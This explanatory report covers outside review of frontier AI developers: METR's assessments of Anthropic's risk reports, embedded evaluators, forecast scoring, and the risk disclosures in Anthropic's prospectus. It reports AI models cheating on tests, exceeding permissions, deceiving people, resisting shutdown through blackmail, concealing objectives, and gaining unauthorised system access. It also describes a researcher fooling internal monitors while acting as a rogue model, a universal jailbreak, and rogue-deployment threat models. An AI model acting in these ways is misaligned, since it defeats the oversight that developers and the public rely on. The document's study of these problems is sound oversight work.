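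METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and it knew of bad behaviour that the tests had missed. In its own tests, METR caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and the previous model in 5, although it had not checked the two in the same way.

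Anthropic's private answers sometimes reduced METR's concerns and sometimes added to them. Anthropic had run an automated scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that staff had then done a basic check of those by hand.

METR said it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That record was less reassuring than it seemed, because an early version of the model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's system during a cybersecurity test in January. Anthropic disclosed this in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). METR's statement was accurate, since the incident happened before the model's release, but nobody at Anthropic or METR knew about it when METR wrote the review.

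This incident came months before the three that Anthropic had disclosed in July. Anthropic's original search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, then searched a broader selection of about 481 million and found nothing else as serious. The outside review therefore helped uncover the incident before METR had read the transcripts.

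### A survey of 16 employees

METR's most critical review, published in May 2026, dealt with automated research. Anthropic had concluded in its February risk report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with modest improvements to the tools around it.

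METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identified several problems with the survey:

- **The answers were too coarse.** The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have given the same result as 16 who thought it was zero.
- **The wording was leading.** The survey's opening told staff that Anthropic would use it to help rule a dangerous capability in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".
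- **Anthropic went back only to the dissenters.** Five people had first given a higher answer, including two who thought the model could already do the job. After Anthropic contacted them, it counted all five as saying no.
- **One of the five had never directly answered.** In March METR had written that all five changed their answers. It learned otherwise only through further correspondence.

Following up only with dissenting respondents can bias a survey even if nobody pressures them. Some people misread any question, and these follow-ups correct only the mistakes that made the model look capable. JPMorgan's spreadsheet error went uncorrected in much the same way. METR, which saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, found no reason to suspect strong pressure.

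People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks with AI tools, but thought the tools had made them about 20% faster. The trial suggests staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, but the flaws in Anthropic's survey made the model look less capable, so the net error is hard to guess.

METR also objected to the question itself. It argued that progress could speed up enormously without any researcher losing a job if AI did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction.

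METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 because METR's own tests and months of public use gave no sign that the model could automate a major field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. The conclusion was therefore probably right, but Anthropic's method might have led to the same conclusion for a more dangerous model.

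### Building an independent case

A reviewer of a company's argument starts with the dangers and evidence the company chose to present. An independent assessor chooses its own questions, which takes more work and access but can reveal things the company did not think to look for.

METR tried the second approach on four companies at once: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and told METR how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what confidential information METR could reveal, and METR then wrote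 the public report.

METR organised the evidence as a detective might, into means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what it found:

- **Means.** METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own computers. Agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth.
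- **Motive.** Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to look as if they had finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.
- **Opportunity.** A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a rogue model, and disabled or fooled its monitoring systems with modest effort. But the monitors could not see the researcher's notes. A model of that time had to write out its reasoning on hard tasks, so the monitors would probably have caught it.

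METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have kept it going against a serious effort to shut it down. It expected the danger to grow substantially within months. These findings are compatible with Anthropic's "very low" risk rating, because a small rogue deployment that the company can stop is not a catastrophe. However, readers learn much more from the findings than from the rating about how far away the danger was.

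METR acknowledged the weaknesses of this arrangement. The companies could not veto the public report, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. The companies could also redact details, and METR mentioned redactions only when it judged the missing details highly relevant to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that mattered little to the overall assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, because its work depends on good relations with them. The lack of comparisons is a considerable loss, since comparing banks' estimates for the same borrower was one of the best ways to spot the low ones.

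### When the evidence is secret

On November 5, 2026, METR published an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and a review of the matching section of the company's August risk report. METR had spent about 11 weeks on internal data and staff interviews, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities roughly twice as fast as before. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times, and reports that METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

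METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that they appeared to have crossed it already.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other AI developers move faster. That motive is partly commercial, but it is also a reasonable safety concern, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could make a race more dangerous. METR could at least list the important evidence it was not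 allowed to discuss, so readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

METR's other autumn review needed much less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. According to a heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the reviewers questioned the report's method but agreed that the risk was low.

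### How much assurance an audit gives

These assessments differ so much in depth that calling them all "external review" is misleading. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, with deeper access and less reliance on the company's word at each level. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and still take much of what the company says on trust. At level 4, they verify its claims continuously, with methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

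METR's reviews up to May 2026 probably fit level 1, because METR had to accept many of Anthropic's answers without checking them. Its November assessment was deeper but covered only one subject at one company.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside assessors commonly get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it. A clear scale of access levels would let a developer state what its auditors could see, and would make it harder to present a week of testing as a full audit.

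### Rerunning tests, reading dissent and surveying staff

Outsiders already rerun some of the developers' tests. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a general technique for getting around them, after six hours of expert work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly verify the final version. A repeat test provides much less assurance if the developer changes the product afterwards.

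Assessors can also attack a safeguard directly. In October 2026 METR announced in its *Updates* that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

Outsiders can also read internal dissent, as METR has done to a limited extent. It saw drafts of critical reviews by Anthropic's own staff, including the one that Evan Hubinger co-wrote and Anthropic published in 2025. METR also asked whether any employee had made a whistleblowing report about the sabotage report, and Anthropic said it had received none about sabotage risks. Formal reviews are useful, but at Brumadinho the most revealing doubts were in staff messages, so an assessor needs to be able to read such messages or talk freely to the people who wrote them.

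Anthropic's August report also included a review by Claude. Claude may notice errors, but it is hardly an independent judge of how dangerous Claude is.

No leading developer appears to have let an outsider run an anonymous staff survey on catastrophic risk. Anthropic's survey of 16 people was not anonymous, since the company knew whom to contact afterwards.

Even in an anonymous survey, employees may worry that their employer could identify them. Survey researchers can address this with a method called randomised response. Suppose 400 employees are asked whether they think the risk is higher than their company's rating implies. Each privately flips a coin, answers yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A yes then reveals little about any individual. If 240 people say yes, about 200 of those answers come from heads, which leaves about 40 from the 200 or so people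 who answered truthfully. So about 20% of staff think the risk is higher, give or take 10 percentage points. The method needs a large group, and with 16 people the result would be close to useless.

### Scoring forecasts of smaller incidents

If developers did publish odds for smaller incidents, outsiders could score them. One measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes:

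$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

Here *f* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

In this invented example, a developer publishes a quarterly forecast of the probability that one of its models will break into an outside organisation's systems, and an auditor privately collects the average estimate of the developer's safety staff.

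| Quarter | Public forecast | Staff forecast | Break-in? | Public penalty | Staff penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | No | 0.0025 | 0.0400 |
| 2 | 5% | 30% | Yes | 0.9025 | 0.4900 |
| 3 | 10% | 40% | No | 0.0100 | 0.1600 |
| 4 | 10% | 50% | Yes | 0.8100 | 0.2500 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.43** | **0.24** |

The public forecasts did much worse than the staff's, and worse than a constant guess of 50%. If the public forecasts had been accurate and the quarters independent, the chance of two or more break-ins would have been only about 3%, compared with 44% under the staff's forecasts. Four quarters are too few to be conclusive, but they would justify asking the company why it published the lower figures.

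A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting its honest estimate, but understating that estimate worsens the score only slightly. A company that believes an event has a 20% chance can expect a score of 0.160 if it reports 20% and 0.183 if it reports 5%, where lower is better. It might accept that difference to avoid delaying a product, so the score would need to carry consequences, as a bank's backtest does.

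Someone outside the developer must also judge whether an incident happened. If the developer fails to notice a break-in, it will record a "no" and get a better score for forecast accuracy than it should. Like a backtest, the score is also nearly useless for very rare events.

No leading developer appears to publish scored forecasts of this kind. METR recommended in 2025 that Anthropic make more predictions about its models' performance, and in March 2026 it still criticised the lack of predictions that tests could prove wrong.

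### Who pays the reviewers and who chooses them

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, although AI companies give it access to their models and free computing credits. Donors fund its work, and in August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. METR can therefore lose a company's goodwill without losing its main funding. Conflicts of interest may remain, however, because donors who worry about AI may prefer alarming results.

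No AI company has accepted a randomly assigned auditor, as the plants in Gujarat had to. The companies choose who reviews them, and unless a law requires an audit, they can decline to invite the same reviewer again. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for the August report.

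The companies have also kept different amounts of control over what reviewers publish:

| Arrangement | The developer's control over publication |
|---|---|
| METR's reviews of March, May and October 2026 | Could veto the whole review |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Could redact its own information or withdraw silently |
| METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic | Could redact confidential information, and METR could say so |
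| METR's team inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Can redact narrow categories, and METR can criticise this publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Can redact confidential information and decline to confirm what staff say |

There is no sign that Anthropic ever used its veto against METR. But a reviewer that knows a company can block its work may soften its criticism beforehand, and readers would never find out.

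### The embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR staff now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, but a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

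Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave an NGO employee-level access and compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison has a major flaw, because a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away.

METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is also paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. In an open letter, a group of evaluators had argued that embedded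 evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture's position resembles that of TÜV SÜD, whose engineers worried about losing Vale's other contracts.

OpenAI has given its evaluators less. On November 16 it signed agreements with four organisations, which Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models might secretly work against the company and whether it would notice. It will publish two reports.
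- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, a narrower project than the broad survey it had proposed.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

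Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't use OpenAI's internal messaging system, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. None of the four projects involves checking whether the company follows its own safety rules. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the voluntary White House accord that it and five other technology companies signed in September.

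Apollo's terms also make it hard to publish what OpenAI employees say. Apollo can use this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI against false rumours, but it gives the company some control over the kind of evidence that an embedded evaluator is there to collect.

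Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak up. All three researchers consider the November agreements a retreat from Altman's promise.

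OpenAI calls these projects a first phase. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their project with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce should also learn how test results affect OpenAI's decisions to release a model.

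## Anthropic's prospectus: existential risk as a disclosure to investors

Outside reviewers see only what an AI developer agrees to show them. Investors are in a stronger position, because a company that sells shares to the public in the United States must describe its main risks, and buyers can sue if the description is misleading. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document offering its shares for sale. In it, the company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

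### What US law asks of a company selling shares

Before it sells shares, a company files a registration statement with the SEC, the securities regulator that sued Vale. This filing is usually made on Form S-1 and consists mostly of the prospectus. SEC rules call for a discussion of the material factors that make the shares a risky investment. The company must explain how each risk affects it but doesn't have to say how likely the risk is. SEC staff check whether the disclosure is adequate and leave investors to judge whether the shares are worth buying.

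A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For events that may never happen, courts use the test the Supreme Court adopted in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, an industrial company, had publicly denied merger talks that were under way, and shareholders who had sold too early sued. The Court held that whether such talks are material depends on the probability of the merger weighed against its magnitude for the company.

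At its offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, which counts shares that employees and others can still claim, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A 10% chance of losing all of that value has an expected cost of $150 billion, which any investor would want to know about. A 1 in 10,000 chance has an expected cost of $150 million, or 0.01% of the company's value, which many would ignore. In the earlier example of a risk that doubles every year, 1 in 10,000 was the risk in the first year and 10% was the risk over ten years. A warning that gives no probability or time period could describe either.

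Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in the offering sue over a false statement of material fact in the prospectus. They can also sue if it omits a material fact that the rules required or that it needed to avoid being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, so a Section 11 claim is much easier to establish than the claims of fraudulent intent that were dropped from the SEC's case against Vale.

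A company can also mislead investors by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had presented misuse of its users' data as a hypothetical risk when it knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused some. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers California, where Anthropic is based, let shareholders sue Facebook over similar wording. The Supreme Court took up Facebook's appeal and then dismissed it without a decision, so the limits of the rule remain unsettled.

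### What the filing says

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had given the SEC a confidential draft. Reuters and other news outlets saw a version in September, and the public filing followed in October. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that risk factors take up 93 of the public filing's 335 pages.

In the best-known sentence of its prospectus, Anthropic says that people "both within our organization" and outside it have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks if its developers lack adequate safeguards, oversight and security. The danger would be greatest if people misused or weaponised the systems, or let them act with a lot of autonomy. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reprints the sentence in full. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says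 its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes a shorter passage, in which Anthropic describes risks to "society" and adds that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful".

The filing is more specific about how Anthropic could lose control of its models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into its successors' training. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also acknowledges that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate.

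Anthropic tells investors that it may not be able to insure itself against these risks. A catastrophic incident could do more harm than any single insurer, or possibly the whole industry, could cover. An insurer's premium would normally give outsiders an independent estimate of the risk. If no insurer will write the policy, investors won't have that estimate.

The filing almost certainly doesn't give a probability of human extinction. Such a figure would have been widely reported, and the news coverage, which picked out the filing's most alarming lines, doesn't attribute any probability of catastrophe to it. Nolan gives a range of 10% to 25%, but that is Dario Amodei's personal estimate, which he made outside the filing.

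### Past incidents and possible ones

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* pointed out that the September draft listed behaviours such as resisting shutdown and acting in ways "resembling blackmail" as possibilities, although AI companies had already reported them. In May 2025, for example, reports described Claude 4 trying to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down.

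Accounts of the public version disagree on whether it says Anthropic's models have already shown blackmail behaviour. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* describes the passage as a warning about future models, while Direct Message News writes that Anthropic acknowledges having seen the behaviour in tests. The second wording would be much safer for Anthropic under the rule about hypothetical risks. Even with the first, an investor would struggle to show that Anthropic had hidden something so widely reported.

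Anthropic seems to have avoided Facebook's mistake when disclosing actual harm. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the public filing cites the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous AI can do. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the filing also describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 targets. Anthropic said it had detected the attempts in September 2025 and that a few of them succeeded.

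### Whether the filing plays the danger down

The prospectus covers more than Anthropic's risk reports, but the company makes weaker claims in it. In its August report, Anthropic gave reasons for its "low" misalignment rating, so METR could examine them and disagree. In the prospectus, Anthropic discusses advanced AI in general and says what "could" happen, which is true of any event with a probability above zero.

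In a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it treats most alignment problems as ordinary business difficulties. He thinks the company wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible.

The prospectus's phrase "concerns have been raised" doesn't tell an investor whether Anthropic's management shares those concerns. Amodei had been much more direct under his own name. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. In September he argued that an extra year or two for safety work could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Evan Hubinger's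 odds of more than 10% came out the same month. The quoted parts of the prospectus don't indicate that senior people at the company had made such statements.

The charge is less fair when applied to the passages on concealment and loss of control. There the company tells investors that it may become worse at measuring whether its product is safe, a serious admission that few companies would make voluntarily.

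Mowshowitz also sees a tension between the risks and the business plan. By his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it intends to achieve recursive self-improvement, the process that worries Hubinger most, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. He adds that Anthropic commits in the filing to embedded evaluators but makes any slowdown depend on the rest of the industry.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe. He attached no condition about competitors. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, this promise, made in a speech, is stronger than the one in the filing, which is the document that buyers can most easily sue over. Amodei may have been speaking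 loosely, but investors should probably rely on the weaker promise.

### Warnings as protection and as advertising

Others think the warnings mainly serve the company. A buyer who has read a specific warning will find it hard to claim later that the company didn't disclose the danger. Congress has limited companies' liability for forecasts that come with proper warnings, but it excluded initial public offerings, so Anthropic has to rely on a similar doctrine that judges developed. Its lawyers therefore had a strong reason to list every risk they could think of.

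Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in the risk section of Anthropic's prospectus, more than four times the 15,600 in Meta's filing. But the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400, and few people think its machines pose an existential risk. Much of the length of Anthropic's section is probably legal habit, so it is weak evidence of how seriously the company takes any particular risk.

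The argument that the warnings are advertising is weaker. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, suggests that AI's enormous risk and potential are together "in some ways" the company's main selling point, since Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety. That is plausible for the company's public image. But Anthropic had to disclose its material risks whether or not they helped sales, and most of the passages quoted in the press describe risks that lead to lost business, lawsuits or new regulation, which make poor advertising.

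Before the filing came out, The State of AI wrote that a warning about human extinction would be "either the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error". It expected Anthropic to describe the danger in terms of reputational harm, regulation and liability. Anthropic did mention existential risk directly, but its disclosure mostly matched the prediction. For instance, it told investors that a serious incident at any AI developer could provoke a public backlash and sweeping rules that "could adversely affect our business".

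Anthropic's lawyers also had a reason to avoid putting a number on the risk. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. An official estimate of 10% would be very useful to those groups in court. A general warning protects Anthropic against shareholder lawsuits and would be much less useful to plaintiffs in other cases.

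### The same risk in SpaceX's prospectus

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* compares the number of pages SpaceX and Anthropic devoted to risk.

| Filing | Pages on risk | Total pages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, June 2026 | 38 | 277 | 14% |
| Anthropic, September draft | 80 | 261 | 31% |
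| Anthropic, October filing | 93 | 335 | 28% |

The newspaper cites Reuters, which wrote in September that few companies, if any, had ever suggested that their product could lead to human extinction. SpaceX had listed three months earlier, so it presumably gave no warning as prominent as Anthropic's. Yet its chief executive, Elon Musk, has himself put the risk as high as 20%.

Anthropic and SpaceX develop the same kind of technology and faced the same disclosure rule, but investors who compared their filings would probably have concluded that Anthropic's AI was more dangerous. SpaceX may have written less about AI risk because it also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, and page counts are a crude measure of what a company admits. But if Anthropic wrote more because it was more candid, the rule has penalised it for disclosing more.

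### Could a missing probability be an illegal omission?

Companies don't have to disclose every material fact, and the rule on risk factors doesn't mention probabilities. An investor who sued Anthropic over the missing probability would therefore have to argue that the warning was misleading without one. For example, if a company warned that its factory could burn down while its own engineers put the chance at one in ten this year, a court might well decide that "could" misled investors.

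An extinction estimate is much more of an opinion than the engineers' figure. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court considered opinions in a registration statement. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had written that it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later sued over some of them. The Court ruled that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about what it knew or how it formed the opinion. For example, a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful shouldn't hide that its lawyers disagreed.

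But the Court didn't require companies to report every internal disagreement. It gave the example of one junior lawyer doubting something that six senior colleagues had approved. Hubinger isn't junior, so the example helps Anthropic little. Anthropic's better defence is that it disclosed concerns within the organisation, and that Hubinger had published his figure seven weeks before the filing. Courts consider what a reasonable investor already knows, and his figure was among the most widely reported facts about the company.

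The claim would be much stronger if Anthropic had made a formal internal estimate and kept it secret, as Vale did for its dam, but no such estimate is publicly known. Unfortunately, because a secret estimate would strengthen the claim, companies have a reason not to make one. Like NASA when it ended its Apollo risk study, a company that never asks its staff to estimate the risk avoids producing an awkward figure that it might have to disclose.

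Anthropic could also argue that any number would mislead investors by looking more precise than it is. Informed people's estimates of extinction risk differ enormously, and there is no record of past cases to test them against. This is a good argument against a single official figure, but a weaker one against publishing a range or the spread of answers from an anonymous staff survey.

Companies already publish some very uncertain estimates. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic reported a $72.4 billion accounting charge for the first half of 2026, mostly because of a rise in the estimated value of notes that convert into its shares, which had no public price at the time. Accountants have agreed methods and recent funding rounds to work from, which extinction forecasters lack, but investors coped with a charge larger than all of Anthropic's revenue up to then.

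It is easier to criticize a company for omitting a figure it already has than one it would have to forecast. Hindustan Times observes that the September draft called safety work "resource-intensive" without saying what Anthropic spends on it. That same month, the company had said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. This figure could help investors judge how much protection they are getting.

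### A harm that leaves nobody to sue

Under Section 11, a buyer can recover at most the difference between the price paid, up to the offer price, and the shares' later value. If a leaked estimate cut Anthropic's share price from the offer price of $83 to $60, buyers could claim $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion for all 980 million shares in the offering, unless Anthropic showed that something else had caused the fall. Buyers could therefore sue before any catastrophe happened, though nobody could sue after one that killed everyone.

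Buyers also have only three years from the offering to sue, which is too short for this kind of risk. In the example where the danger doubles every year for a decade, more than 99% of it comes after those three years. Buyers must also show that their shares came from the offering. The Tech Portal reports that about 3.6 billion existing shares can be sold before the usual restrictions end, so people who buy in the market may be unable to prove this.

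A purely financial investor may not even care about the probability of extinction. Mowshowitz remarks that if Anthropic kills everyone, its shares and its bonds will perform identically. So will everything else the investor could have bought. Let *p* be the chance of extinction, and let *A* and *B* be the expected returns on Anthropic and on some other investment if people survive. The investor prefers Anthropic when

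$$(1-p)\,A > (1-p)\,B$$

The factor (1 − *p*) cancels unless it is zero, so the choice depends only on whether *A* is larger than *B*. By this reasoning, the severity of the worst possible outcome makes it immaterial to investors.

The argument is correct about extinction, but it ignores lesser disasters. An AI system that killed thousands of people could ruin Anthropic without affecting a bank or a supermarket chain. A company whose safety staff put the probability of extinction at 10% should presumably also expect more accidents, delayed models and government intervention than one whose staff put it at 0.1%. Investors could then learn something from the estimate about *A*, which doesn't cancel. This is probably the best argument for calling the missing probability material, although it depends on an indirect link that a court might not accept.

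Disclosure to investors also doesn't help people who own no shares. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argues that AI needs a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else. Securities law can't easily provide one, because it is meant to protect people as investors.

### How investors and officials responded

Investors wanted more shares than Anthropic had planned to sell, so the company raised the number on offer from 825 million to about 980 million. On November 18 it priced them at $83, above its range of $70 to $78. The sale raised $81.3 billion, making it the largest initial offering on record. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the shares began trading on the Nasdaq the next day at $111.50, 34% above the offering price. They closed at $97.17.

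The high price is little evidence that buyers dismissed the warning. Many had known about it since September, and a rational investor who fully believed it could still have bought the shares, because avoiding Anthropic would not protect anyone from extinction. Some did worry about the smaller dangers. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question was how "model misbehavior" would affect AI companies' ability to grow.

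Shareholders who want Anthropic to be more careful can do little except sell their shares, because the seven founders together control 50.1% of the vote and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. This arrangement also protects the company from pressure by shareholders who want it to be less careful, which may be its main purpose.

When a Los Angeles Times columnist asked Anthropic about the prospectus during the offering, the company declined to comment, citing the quiet-period rules that restrict what companies say while they are selling shares. Those rules prevent companies from talking up the price, but they can also discourage frank discussion of risk while investors are deciding whether to buy.

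The offering drew political criticism from several sides. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei that the risks "demand greater scrutiny" before they become entangled with public markets, and later said regulators were "asleep at the switch". The investor David Sacks, who favours faster AI development, had said in September that the offering "must be paused" until someone investigated Jacob Coxon's claims about the company.

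The SEC's decision to let the sale go ahead doesn't mean it endorsed the wording. Its staff normally send a company written comments on its drafts. The SEC publishes these letters and the company's replies no sooner than 20 business days after it finishes its review, which for Anthropic means mid-December 2026 at the earliest. The letters should show whether the staff asked how likely Anthropic thought a catastrophe was, or asked it to describe any possible risk as something that had already happened.

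## Laws that make AI developers report their own catastrophic-risk assessments

US securities law required Anthropic to warn its investors, but it doesn't require AI developers to assess the danger their models pose to the public. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) comes closer. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to send the state summaries of some of their own assessments. The European Union, New York and Illinois have adopted similar rules. A developer can apparently comply with all of these rules without quantifying the risk.

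### Who SB 53 covers

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required outside audits of the largest developers and a "kill switch" for their models (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Experts he had convened then outlined an approach known as "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they have most of the expertise, while government bodies get the power to check their claims. Newsom signed SB 53, which follows this approach, in September 2025.

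AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law in full. The law applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A supercomputer doing a billion billion operations a second would take about three years to do that many. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

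SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

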